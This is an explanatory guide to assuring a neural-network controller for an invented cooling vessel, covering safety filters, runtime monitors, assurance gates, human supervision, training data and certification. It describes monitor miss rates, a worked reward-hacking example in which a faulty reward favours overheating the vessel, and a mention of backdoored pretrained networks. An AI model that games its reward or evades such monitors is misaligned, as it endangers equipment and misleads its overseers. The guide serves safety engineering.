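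Singletary and colleagues used a simpler method for the F-16. Their filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately. A state counts as safe if the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits throughout and bring it to a known safe condition within a fixed time. The smallest margin in the simulation, *h*, measures how much room is left. The filter then blends the two commands:

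command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

Here λ = e^(−β*h*) while *h* is positive, and λ = 1 once the margin is gone. The designer chooses β, which determines how abruptly the backup takes over.

For the vessel, the backup command is a fully open valve, and the worst-case margin is 387 °C minus the current temperature. Suppose that β is 0.2 per degree and the network commands the valve to open 20%:

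| Temperature | Margin *h* | λ | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 °C | 17 °C | 0.03 | 23% open |
| 380 °C | 7 °C | 0.25 | 40% open |
| 387 °C | 0 °C | 1 | 100% open |

The developer has to prove that the backup works from every state the filter counts as safe, and that the model behind the simulation is accurate enough.

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the place of a learned controller and tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a virtual fence. The filter completed all 14 test points, and the team reports no violations except the small overshoots in g-force. This is good evidence that the method works on a full-sized aircraft, but 14 tests are only weak evidence of a low failure rate. A filter that failed in one attack out of ten would still have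 a 23% chance of passing them all, assuming the tests were independent. A network might also produce rapid or erratic commands that no pilot would give.

The flights also revealed drawbacks. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. A sharper blend could reduce the bobbing, but it would take more control from the pilot near the limit. The filter also began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor. A filter protects only against the hazards it is designed to handle, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team thinks additional limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle to the airflow might help prevent this.

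Its guarantee also depends on the model. The F-16 team treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. For processes that are hard to model, developers can train a network to supply the safety boundary, called a barrier certificate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the certificate may become invalid when the real process behaves differently from the one in training. The paper presents a check that compares the certificate with the system's observed behaviour and keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level. In a test on a robot policy, computing the certificate and the check averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means the certificate has become doubtful, which may happen well before or after the system is in danger.

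A filter could reduce how often the vessel's trip has to act, but it could not guarantee that the trip would never be needed. With the same 2.6-second reaction time, the valve would have to open fully at 367 °C to keep the worst-case peak below 380 °C, and 367 °C is below the vessel's normal temperature.

### Input monitors

An input monitor looks for signs that the network is working outside the conditions for which its developer has evidence. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well three such monitors worked with a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the rules of the operating domain. Another compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training images.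 The last one examined values inside the network and rejected results whose values differed from those of correct detections. (Strictly speaking, this last one monitors the network's response to the input.)

The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The monitors missed most of them:

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors missed | Share of all images rejected although the network was right |
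|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 77% | 15.9% |
| Training data | 80% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 80% | 6.6% |
| All three | 52% | 31.1% |

Adding monitors caught more errors but also rejected more good results. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

The underlying difficulty is that a network may cope with an unusual image and fail on an ordinary one. In further tests on artificially damaged images, the training-data monitor caught every error under the heaviest random noise, but only by rejecting every image. With a moderate frosted blur, it missed about 85% of the errors. These results come from one small network and deliberately simple monitors, so better designs may score higher.

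The cooling network has only a few sensor readings, which engineers can check against fixed ranges. Unfamiliar combinations of readings are harder to catch. Coolant pressure and flow may each be within their usual ranges, but high pressure with almost no flow could indicate a blockage that never occurred in the training data.

A monitor must also raise the alarm in time. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by neural networks. One type of monitor, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, averaged 26.5% in the evaluation. Each monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the episodes where the alarm time could be compared with the moment recovery became impossible. That moment often came early in the episode, so even a good monitor would have had little time.

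Hobbs and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a small satellite in orbit. A network steered the satellite to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A statistical monitor used the network's internal values to predict its performance. The predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The satellite was turning away from its target to avoid the Sun, as intended, so the monitor predicted a loss of performance, not a safety failure. One event is also too few to establish a miss rate. Hobbs and colleagues left the results of the satellite's safety guardrail for later publication.

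Developers should therefore measure false alarms, misses and usable warning time, and choose the alarm threshold on separate data, as *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends. Even small false-alarm rates matter for a fast controller. The cooling network runs 864,000 times a day, so a monitor that raised a false alarm once in a million checks would interrupt it almost daily. Flooding the vessel each time would be wasteful, so an input alarm should instead transfer control to the conventional temperature controller, while the trip remains ready in case the temperature rises.

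Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors of this kind and against treating a network's confidence score as a probability. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells this type of system, adds that a model's confidence has the same blind spots as the model. An input monitor can reduce how often the vessel needs its trip, but the evidence so far does not justify replacing the trip with a monitor.

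### Replacing the network without a new safety argument

If the monitor and fallback carry the safety claim, a developer might expect to be free to retrain or replace the network. This would be a large practical benefit, because retraining can change a network's behaviour everywhere. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that it is possible under certain conditions. They consider a gate that decides in every cycle which commands may reach the actuator and otherwise engages a fallback. The main conditions are:

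- **No bypass:** the network has no other route to the actuator, and cannot persuade the gate to relax its checks, for example by reporting high confidence.
- **A safe set:** the gate approves a whole set of commands, and none of them is unsafe.
- **A certified fallback:** the fallback keeps the system safe whenever the gate engages it, whatever the network did before.
- **Valid bounds on the state:** the gate's estimate of the system's true state allows for enough error, and does so for any network.
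- **A single gate:** the proof does not cover several gates on separate control channels.

The probability of an unsafe event is then at most Γ + Σε + η, which has no term for the network. Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside its estimated bounds. Σε is the sum over all cycles of the probability that the gate approves a set containing a command that is unsafe for at least one state within those bounds. η is the probability that the fallback or another design assumption fails.

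The need for a safe set rules out the common shortcut of testing each proposed command separately. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe commands, and a network that proposes only unsafe commands keeps trying until one passes. If the test errors are independent, an unsafe command gets through 40% of the time within 10 tries and 92% of the time within 50. This can happen even if the network wasn't designed to defeat the test, since many planners routinely try again after a rejection.

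A gate that applies a fixed calculation can avoid this problem and reduce ε to zero. The vessel's trip is such a gate. Below 380 °C it permits any valve position, because even a closed valve raises the temperature by at most 0.5 °C in one cycle, and the trip can still recover from that. At 380 °C it overrides the controller and opens the valve. Wan and colleagues show that Simplex is the special case in which the monitor knows the state exactly.

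Real monitors rarely do. Imagine that the vessel's thermometer gives the same reading for a uniform 375 °C and for a vessel with a hidden hot spot at 390 °C. The network may safely keep control in one case but not in the other. For two such states, Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability that the gate approves something unsafe in the dangerous state, β is the probability that it blocks the useful command in the harmless state, and δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two. If the data are identical, δ is zero. A gate that blocks the network in only 10% of harmless cases must then approve an unsafe command in at least 90% of dangerous ones. If a second sensor raised δ to 0.3, the figure would still be at least 60%. No cleverer calculation on the same data can escape this limit. The developer has to add better sensors, prove that hot spots cannot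 occur, permit only commands that are safe in both states, or use the fallback.

The proof requires η to hold for every possible network. This is also difficult with physical equipment, because a trip that sometimes fails on demand will fail more often if a worse network makes more demands on it. A trip that fails once in 1,000 demands meets the owner's target only if the network loses control no more than once a year. If a replacement network lost control every month, damage would occur about once in 83 years with the same trip. A network that constantly moved a shared valve could also wear it out and weaken the fallback.

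The claim is therefore true of the switching logic but only partly true of the vessel's full safety argument. If the trip met the target of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the owner could replace the network without recalculating the rate of damage, provided the new network did not affect the trip's equipment. With a weaker trip, the developer would have to show that the new network did not raise the demand rate. The ALARP comparison with a conventional controller would also need repeating, and in aviation the minimum level for the network would still apply.

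### The human supervisor

Where no conventional system can do the AI's job, Adelard expects the fallback to be a person. The operator's most obvious limit as a protective layer is time. If a manual command takes the same 2.6 seconds to have its full effect, the operator has only 3.4 of the 6 seconds before damage to notice the problem, understand it and act. An operator who waited for an alarm at 380 °C would have 1.4 seconds. The developer should therefore not count the operator as protection against a fast rise in temperature.

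Operators are more useful against slow problems. They may notice a drifting sensor, a gradual loss of coolant pressure or a growing number of trips, and can take the network out of service before it causes an emergency. They need records of past commands and trips, a clear display of which controller is in charge, and the authority to stop the network.

Over-reliance can weaken this protection. Adelard explains that people may trust an AI system too much because it handled easy cases well or worked well before conditions changed. They may also assume that it performs equally well across its whole range. Too many false alarms, however, lead operators to ignore genuine ones. In the runway experiment, about three-quarters of the combined monitors' rejections were false alarms, so an operator who had to respond to each one would soon have good reason to doubt them.

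Operator skill is a further limit. The better the network performs, the less practice operators get at controlling the vessel by hand, and when they do have to take over, conditions are likely to be difficult. Adelard says operators need to be able to do the task themselves, manually or with conventional tools, but gives no figures for how fast that ability fades. The owner can schedule regular periods of manual control and hold timed, unannounced drills. Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing handovers with people while a system is still a prototype, when designers can change the interface. If the safety case relies on an operator acting within two minutes, the drill results should show how often operators on each shift did so.

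### Evidence to file

The architecture can support a safety claim only for the system that the developer analysed, so the records have to describe that system precisely.

| Evidence | What to record for the cooling vessel | Changes that require a new review |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Which hardware and software belong to the network, the trip and any filter, and the assurance level of each | Moving a function across a boundary |
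| Data flows | The path of every signal from sensor to valve, including delays, shared parts and any route around the trip | A new connection, sensor or processing step |
| Proof of the switching rule | The derivation of 387 °C, the reason for choosing 380 °C, and support for the heating rate, reaction time and sensor error | A different valve, heat source or thermometer |
| Demonstration of recovery | The peak temperature after a switch from every state the network could have created | A wider operating domain or a change to the fallback |
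| Monitor performance | Misses, false alarms and warning times on data not used to set the thresholds | Retraining or a distribution shift |
| Human response | Drill results for each action credited to an operator | New staff, alarms or displays |

Demonstrating recovery needs the most care, because a switching state includes more than the temperature. When the trip acts, the valve may be closed, half open or still moving in the wrong direction. Coolant pressure may be at its lowest permitted value, and the thermometer may be reading low. The developer can cover most combinations in simulation and repeat the worst ones on the real valve while the vessel is at a lower temperature. Tests that always start with a half-open valve and full coolant pressure could miss the worst case. For example, if low pressure and a closed valve together increased the reaction time to 4.1 seconds, the vessel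 would reach 400.5 °C, and the designer would have to lower the trip setting or fit a faster valve.

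## Training method and training data

The trip protects the vessel whatever the network commands, but two parts of the safety argument still depend on the network. The developer has assumed that the network loses control no more than once a year, and must show that it performs better than a conventional controller. The evidence for both starts with how the network was trained. A reviewer has no detailed specification to check, and the training method determines what the reviewer can check instead.

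| Training method | What takes the place of a specification | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Recorded inputs, each with a right answer | The answers are right and the records cover the operating domain |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward score and, usually, a simulator | A high score means safe behaviour, and the simulator matches the plant |
| Learning that continues in service | Either of the above, plus whatever data the plant produces later | Every change the network could make to itself is safe |

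### Supervised learning

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. For the vessel, each x is a set of sensor readings, and each y, called a label, is the right valve position for those readings. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as learning a function *h* that approximates *f*, the unknown function that relates each x to its label. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far *h* is from *f*.

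The loss measures how closely the network's outputs match the labels and does not measure safety. If the labels come from operators who habitually opened the valve too late, a network with zero loss will also open it too late. Label quality can matter as much as the choice of network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled medical data. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists adjudicated their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. The vessel's developer can check labels more directly by replaying each one in a model of the vessel and rejecting any that let the temperature reach 380 °C when a better command would have prevented it.

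A controller also affects its own future inputs. Suppose the operators always opened the valve by the time the vessel reached 375 °C, so the records contain almost nothing above that temperature. If the network opens the valve slightly late, the vessel enters conditions for which the network has almost no examples, and its next command may be worse. A low average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the vessel will stay cool. The developer has to test the network by letting it control a simulated vessel, and later a physical rig, where each command changes the next reading.

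A network can also overfit, which means it learns accidental features of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Adelard gives the example of a medical network that learns to recognise the name of the hospital on an X-ray because most of the positive cases came from there. If all the vessel's records of a worn valve came from one winter, the network might associate wear with cold coolant and respond wrongly to a worn valve in July.

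### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer needs a reward that favours safe behaviour but does not have to know the right valve position. Adelard's test is whether meeting all the requirements also produces the best possible reward. Reward hacking is when a network gets a high reward through behaviour the developer did not want.

A developer can easily write a faulty reward for the vessel. Suppose each simulated episode lasts 10 minutes, or 6,000 cycles. The network loses an average of 0.1 points per cycle for using coolant and straying from 370 °C, and loses 100 points if the trip acts, which also ends the episode. A network that controls the vessel properly for the full 10 minutes scores −600. One that closes the valve and overheats the vessel can trigger the trip after 20 cycles at the worst heating rate, and scores about −102. Training would therefore favour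 the network that overheats the vessel. The developer could raise the penalty above 600 points or let the episode continue after the trip, but would first have to notice the problem, which they could not do from the score alone.

Another approach separates safety from performance. The network maximises its reward subject to a limit on a second score, the cost:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

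The cost might be the number of trip demands per episode, and *d* the largest acceptable average. Once the average reaches this limit, the network can't accept more trips to save coolant. But because the limit applies to an average, a network can satisfy it and still behave badly in a few episodes. One demand a year is one in 52,560 ten-minute episodes, so if the simulator produced difficult conditions as rarely as the plant does, the network would have almost no examples of them to learn from.

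The developer needs separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. If the simulated valve opens half a second too quickly, the simulator understates the temperature rise by 2.5 °C at the worst heating rate. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to record the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the runs, and note that the simulator may need separate approval. Adelard doubts that a developer can build much confidence in a network trained only on simulated data, because nobody can predict how small differences in the data will affect the result. It accepts simulation as a way to make up for weaknesses in other data.

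### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component while its developers are still working on it. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

| Stage | What enters | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that the component must meet |
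| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking them |
| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements with a justification, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | A chosen model, a development log and test results |
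| 5. Verification | The model's requirements, verification data and the chosen model | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | The chosen model, system requirements and descriptions, and operational scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage produces part of the safety argument. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* links to published examples for wildfire detection, emergency braking and sepsis treatment.

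In the first stage, the vessel's developer decides what the network must achieve, given that the trip exists. If the safety claim relies on the trip, the network must keep demands on the trip below one a year. A conventional controller could have the same requirement.

The second stage turns this aim into something the developer can measure. To keep the temperature below the trip setting of 380 °C despite a reaction time of up to 2.6 seconds, the network must command full opening no later than:

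380 − 2.6 × heating rate

At 3 °C per second, the formula gives 372.2 °C. Above about 3.8 °C per second, it gives a temperature below 370 °C, in which case the network should open the valve at once, and the trip may still act. The rule sets only the latest safe moment, so the network can still choose better commands before then.

Hawkins and colleagues require the model to meet both performance and robustness requirements. A robust model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For example, the vessel's network might have to obey the rule even when the thermometer is off by 1 °C. They also want requirements to reflect the consequences of each error, since mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 is less serious than mistaking it for 70. For the vessel, too little coolant is worse than too much. Before any training, the developer can check the requirements by simulating an imaginary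 controller that obeys them exactly. If the simulated vessel still overheats, the requirements are wrong.

The third stage produces separate data for development, internal testing and verification. The developers use the development and internal testing data. The verification team collects the verification data to find realistic ways of making the network fail. The team keeps this data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to pass those particular cases without fixing the general weakness.

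In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models and choose the one that best balances the requirements. The verification team tests that model in the fifth stage, and the sixth covers its behaviour in the complete system. Under AMLAS, developers are expected to return to an earlier stage when a result is poor. Paterson and colleagues explain that a verification failure may lead to a new robustness requirement and then to more data.

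### Data requirements for the vessel

AMLAS asks for data requirements of four kinds. Relevance is how well the data match the intended use, and accuracy is whether the readings and labels are correct. Completeness is how much of the operating domain the data cover, and balance is how the data are distributed across it. For the invented vessel, the developer might write:

| Property | Sample requirement |
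|---|---|
| Relevance | Every record shall come from this type of vessel, with the same model of thermometer in the same position, or shall have a written justification. |
| Accuracy | Temperatures shall be within 1 °C of a calibrated reference, and recorded times within 10 milliseconds of the true time. |
| Completeness | For every combination of heating rate, valve response time and coolant pressure in the operating domain, the development data shall contain at least 200 separate heating episodes, including at least 20 from physical equipment. |
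| Balance | Rapid heating shall make up at least 20% of the training episodes. |

The developer has to justify these numbers. To support the figure of 200, the developer could train networks on 50, 100, 200 and 400 episodes per combination and see where performance stops improving. The completeness requirement counts episodes rather than single readings because most readings are nearly identical to the one before, so counting them would overstate coverage.

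To meet the balance requirement, Adelard suggests making dangerous events more common in the training data than in normal operation, since a network may otherwise perform poorly on them. If the test data have the same artificial mix, the developer must weight the results by how often each condition occurs in operation before estimating a failure rate.

### Finding and filling a gap

To check completeness, the developer divides each condition into bands and counts the episodes in every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a road-sign detector must handle 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The vessel has only 27 combinations if the developer uses three bands each for heating rate, valve response time and coolant pressure.

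Suppose two years of plant records contain 4,012 heating episodes. Adding the three pressure bands together gives:

| Heating rate | New valve (responds within 1.6 s) | Part-worn valve (1.6 to 2.1 s) | Worn valve (2.1 to 2.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 °C per second | 2,310 | 1,050 | 290 |
| 1 to 2.5 °C per second | 240 | 85 | 12 |
| Above 2.5 °C per second | 21 | 4 | 0 |

The records contain no episodes of rapid heating with a worn valve. If the two conditions were unrelated, about two such episodes would be likely in this period, so the gap may be due to chance. At that rate, the plant would take about 20 years to produce 20 episodes. The gap may also exist because operators reduced the heating whenever they knew the valve was worn, in which case the records would reflect a precaution that the network does not take.

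The missing episodes matter because a network trained on rapid heating only with new valves may learn to open the valve too late for a worn one. At 3 °C per second, a new valve can keep the temperature below 380 °C if the network commands full opening by 375.2 °C. A worn valve responds a second later, so the temperature reaches 383 °C and the trip has to act. The trip protects the vessel, but every such event counts against the allowance of one demand a year.

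The developer could fill the gap in four steps:

1. Fit a worn valve from the maintenance store to a test rig and measure its response at low, normal and high coolant pressure.
2. Adjust the simulator's valve model until it reproduces those measurements, and check it against rig runs that the team did not use for the adjustment.
3. Generate the simulated episodes, add at least 20 rig runs for each pressure band, and record which are which.
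4. Give the verification team its own rig runs, preferably with a different worn valve.

The last step guards against an error in the simulator. If the same faulty valve model produced the training, test and verification data, the network would pass every test and fail on the real valve. Similarly, Adelard notes that when one data set is split into training and test portions, the test shows that the network fits the data but cannot reveal a fault that affects both portions.

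Alternatively, the owner could replace every valve before its response time reaches 2.1 seconds. This would remove the combination from the operating domain and may cost less than the rig. The safety case would then depend on someone regularly measuring the valves' response times and acting on the results.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

The original AMLAS guidance concentrates on supervised learning that ends before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the third stage, where the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of the three data sets, because a reinforcement learner generates its data as it acts. The four data properties still apply. The simulator has to reproduce real behaviour (accuracy),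 cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance). The training plan has to make the learner visit enough different situations (balance).

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. The reward increased as the vehicle approached the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle. The developers tested the trained network from random starting positions. A verification team then ran its own random tests and added 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

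| Measure | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The network passed both sets of random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the third stage and revise its plans. The vessel's verification team could likewise start episodes at 378 °C with the valve closed and coolant pressure low.

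The test results are weak evidence that the network meets its requirements. With 1,000 trials, the 60.2% success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, and some missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.9. The printed formulas for a mathematical check of the same requirements also mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. A similar mistake in a reward function could train the network to do the wrong thing.

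The example also does not test whether the simulator matches reality, because the vehicle existed only in the simulator. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They also want to study an overlap between the third and fourth stages. Developers design the reward in the fourth stage, but it influences which situations the network explores, which affects the data properties set in the third.

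### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to the same problem learning assurance. According to NASA slides, the main aims of EASA's first guidelines were to extend existing assurance methods to the learning process and to create a framework for managing data. An EASA concept paper divides the work into topics that include planning, requirements and architecture management, and data management. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes its wider approach to AI as human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented.

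EASA's requirements and data management correspond to the second and third stages of AMLAS, and evidence that a developer gathers for one approach should be useful for the other. The approaches differ more in purpose. AMLAS is voluntary guidance for any industry and produces a safety argument about one component in one system. EASA is turning its approach into rules for approving aviation products, which cover human factors and ethics as well as learning assurance.

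Those rules are still incomplete. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will follow. EASA has already added reinforcement learning to the third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until August 2026.

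The aviation industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee that two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019. The standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from that month, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target.

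The target date for ED-324 has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the standard as a draft. A separate report on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of gaps in the standard, is due in June 2027. Developers who use the draft should therefore record its version, and those who use reinforcement learning should expect to need additional methods.

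### Why a retrained network needs new evidence

Suppose the developer adds the worn-valve episodes and trains the network again. The new data concern one rare combination, but the change can affect every command. A controller with a single weight shows why:

valve opening (%) = *w* × (temperature − 368)

With *w* = 10, the valve is 20% open at 370 °C and fully open at 378 °C. The worn-valve episodes reward earlier opening, so training raises *w* to 15. The valve then opens fully at 374.7 °C, as intended, but it is also 30% open at 370 °C, which uses more coolant in normal operation. A 1 °C fluctuation in the thermometer reading moves the valve by 15 percentage points instead of 10, so the valve may wear out sooner.

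A real network has many more weights and can partly separate the two situations, but both situations still share weights. Adelard notes that presenting the same training data in a different order can significantly alter the resulting model, so even reordering the data is likely to require complete revalidation.

For conventional software, engineers decide what to test again through an impact analysis, which traces a change to the parts it could affect. The same analysis works for the system around the network, but it cannot divide the network itself into affected and unaffected parts. For the vessel, a reasonable plan would be:

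| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New data, data order, random seed or training settings | All tests of the network and the estimate of the trip's demand rate | Hazard analysis, trip evidence, and tests of the software that runs the network |
| Different network size or structure | All of the above, plus speed and memory tests | Hazard analysis and trip evidence |
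| New type of thermometer or valve | Relevance of all existing data, system tests and the calculation behind the trip setting | Hazard analysis, if the part introduces no new hazard |
| Wider operating domain | Requirements, data coverage, all network tests and the demonstration of recovery | Tests of unchanged equipment within its original limits |

The developer can order the tests to find problems early. It might begin with the worn-valve cases that prompted the retraining, then run the old and new networks on a large set of past readings and examine every case where their commands differ by more than a few percentage points. If the differences cluster at low coolant pressure, the developer can investigate that range first. The full tests are still needed even if the networks agree closely, because the two may differ on readings that are not in the set.

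Verification data also become less useful with repeated use. Once developers learn which cases the network failed, they can train it on similar ones, so a later pass is weaker evidence. The verification team should describe failures only in general terms where possible, and keep some data unused for testing the final version.

All this means that updates take a lot of work. Adelard warns that maintaining the justification may be feasible only where the developer expects very few changes to the system or its surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for methods that are "sufficient and proportional" to assure a revision, but still requires safety assurance for each new version.

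### Learning in service

There is a safety argument for continuous learning as well as a commercial one. A network that kept learning could adjust as the valve wore, deposits built up in the vessel or the coolant supply changed with the seasons. Adelard sees the greatest benefit where inputs drift slowly, and adds that such a system could also respond to feedback from operators. A frozen network may gradually become less suitable in the same conditions, and its owner has to notice the change and pay for more training and tests.

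The FAA calls a frozen model "learned" AI and one that keeps changing "learning" AI. Developers cannot qualify each version of learning AI, so they would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The cooling network could in principle change 864,000 times a day. Even one new version a day would be too many if a full set of tests took two weeks.

A learning network can also acquire faults from faulty data. Suppose the thermometer reads 5 °C low for a night. A frozen network supplies too little coolant that night but behaves normally once someone replaces the thermometer. A learning network may adjust to the false readings and keep the faulty adjustments after the repair. The FAA lists anomalous, inaccurate and ungeneralisable information among the things such a system could learn, and considers learning systems a subject for continuing research. It suggests that they may need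 new regulations, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

Evidence from several plants would also be harder to combine if each network kept learning separately. Ten vessels with the same frozen network provide ten years of experience with it every year. With separate learning, the ten controllers would soon differ, and a good record at one plant would be weak evidence about the others.

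Developers can get some of the benefits without letting the network change itself. The FAA describes a process in which they record data in service, retrain the network separately, and test the new version before releasing it. For the vessel, conventional software could also measure the valve's response time at every movement and supply it to the frozen network as an input, so that the network could open a worn valve earlier. The developer would still need data for every response time in the operating domain, but could test the resulting behaviour before the network entered service.

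### Records to keep

Reviewers cannot reconstruct training from the finished network, so the developer has to keep records from the start. Adelard recommends configuration control (strict version tracking) for everything that could affect the final behaviour.

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | Source, date, equipment, calibration, labelling method, every cleaning step and, for simulated data, the simulator's version and configuration |
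| Independence of test data | How the team divided the data, who had access to the verification set, and every occasion on which the team used it |
| Training settings | Network structure, loss or reward, data order, rule for stopping, software versions and hardware |
| Random seeds | The numbers that determined the starting weights and other random choices, for every training run |
| Rejected models | How many the team trained, their test results and why it rejected them |
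| Final choice | The reason for choosing this model, the compromises it involved, and an exact copy of its weights |

If the developer starts from someone else's trained network, its provenance needs particular attention. Adelard warns that such a network may contain an accidental or malicious backdoor that makes it misbehave in specific circumstances. The cooling network is small enough to train from scratch, which avoids this problem.

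The team has to divide the records by episode to keep the test data independent of the training data. If it instead assigned individual readings at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, about 96% of the test readings would have an immediate neighbour in the training data, recorded 100 milliseconds earlier or later and at most 0.5 °C different. The network could then do well by memorizing its training data, and the test would hardly measure how it handles new conditions.

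Recorded random seeds let another team repeat the training, although differences in hardware or software can still change the result slightly. They also show how many attempts the developer made, which affects how much a good score means. For example, 20 networks that each lose control in 1% of episodes should average about 10 failures each in 1,000 test episodes. If their failures are independent, the best of the 20 will typically fail only four or five times by chance and appear twice as good as it is. A reviewer who sees only that network's score cannot detect this. If the developer keeps the rejected networks, the reviewer can allow for the selection and rely instead on the chosen network's results on verification data that were not used to choose it.

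## What explanations of a controller's decisions can prove

Training records show how a developer made a network, but not why the network holds the valve half open at 376 °C. Explanation methods are meant to supply that reason. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network does, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. Only a faithful explanation is useful as evidence. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm because it gives people a reason to stop investigating the network's behaviour.

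### Who needs an explanation

Four groups of people ask for explanations, and they have different questions and different amounts of time.

| Person | Typical question about the cooling network | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did it open the valve late in this simulated run? | Days |
| Assessor | Does it respond sensibly to heating rate and coolant pressure everywhere in the operating domain? | Weeks |
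| Operator | Should I take it out of service now? | Seconds to minutes |
| Investigator | What led to the command it gave at 03:12 last Tuesday? | Weeks or months |

The developer and the investigator need local explanations, which cover one command. The assessor needs a global explanation, which covers the network's behaviour as a whole. Even many local explanations do not make a global one, because the network may behave differently in cases they don't cover.

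The operator may not need to know why the controller made an error. Adelard distinguishes explaining an error from controlling it, which means stopping it from causing more harm. An operator who sees the valve closing while the temperature rises can switch to the conventional controller and leave others to find the cause.

Existing standards do little to help developers tell these needs apart. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, found that medical AI standards mention transparency but set no specific expectations for regulators, clinicians or patients.

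### Models simple enough to read

The best explanation of a controller is the controller itself, provided that a person can read it. Suppose the following formula controlled the vessel, with the result limited to between 0 and 100%:

valve opening (%) = 10 × (temperature − 368) + 15 × heating rate

A reviewer can rearrange this to find that the valve opens fully at 378 − 1.5 × heating rate. The safety requirement derived earlier is that it opens fully by 380 − 2.6 × heating rate. At 1 °C per second, the valve opens fully at 376.5 °C, which is early enough. At 3 °C per second, it opens fully at 373.5 °C, which is 1.3 °C too late, so the trip may have to act. Changing the 15 in the original formula to 26 corrects the fault at every heating rate, but the reviewer can also see that it makes the valve react more strongly to noise in the measured rate.

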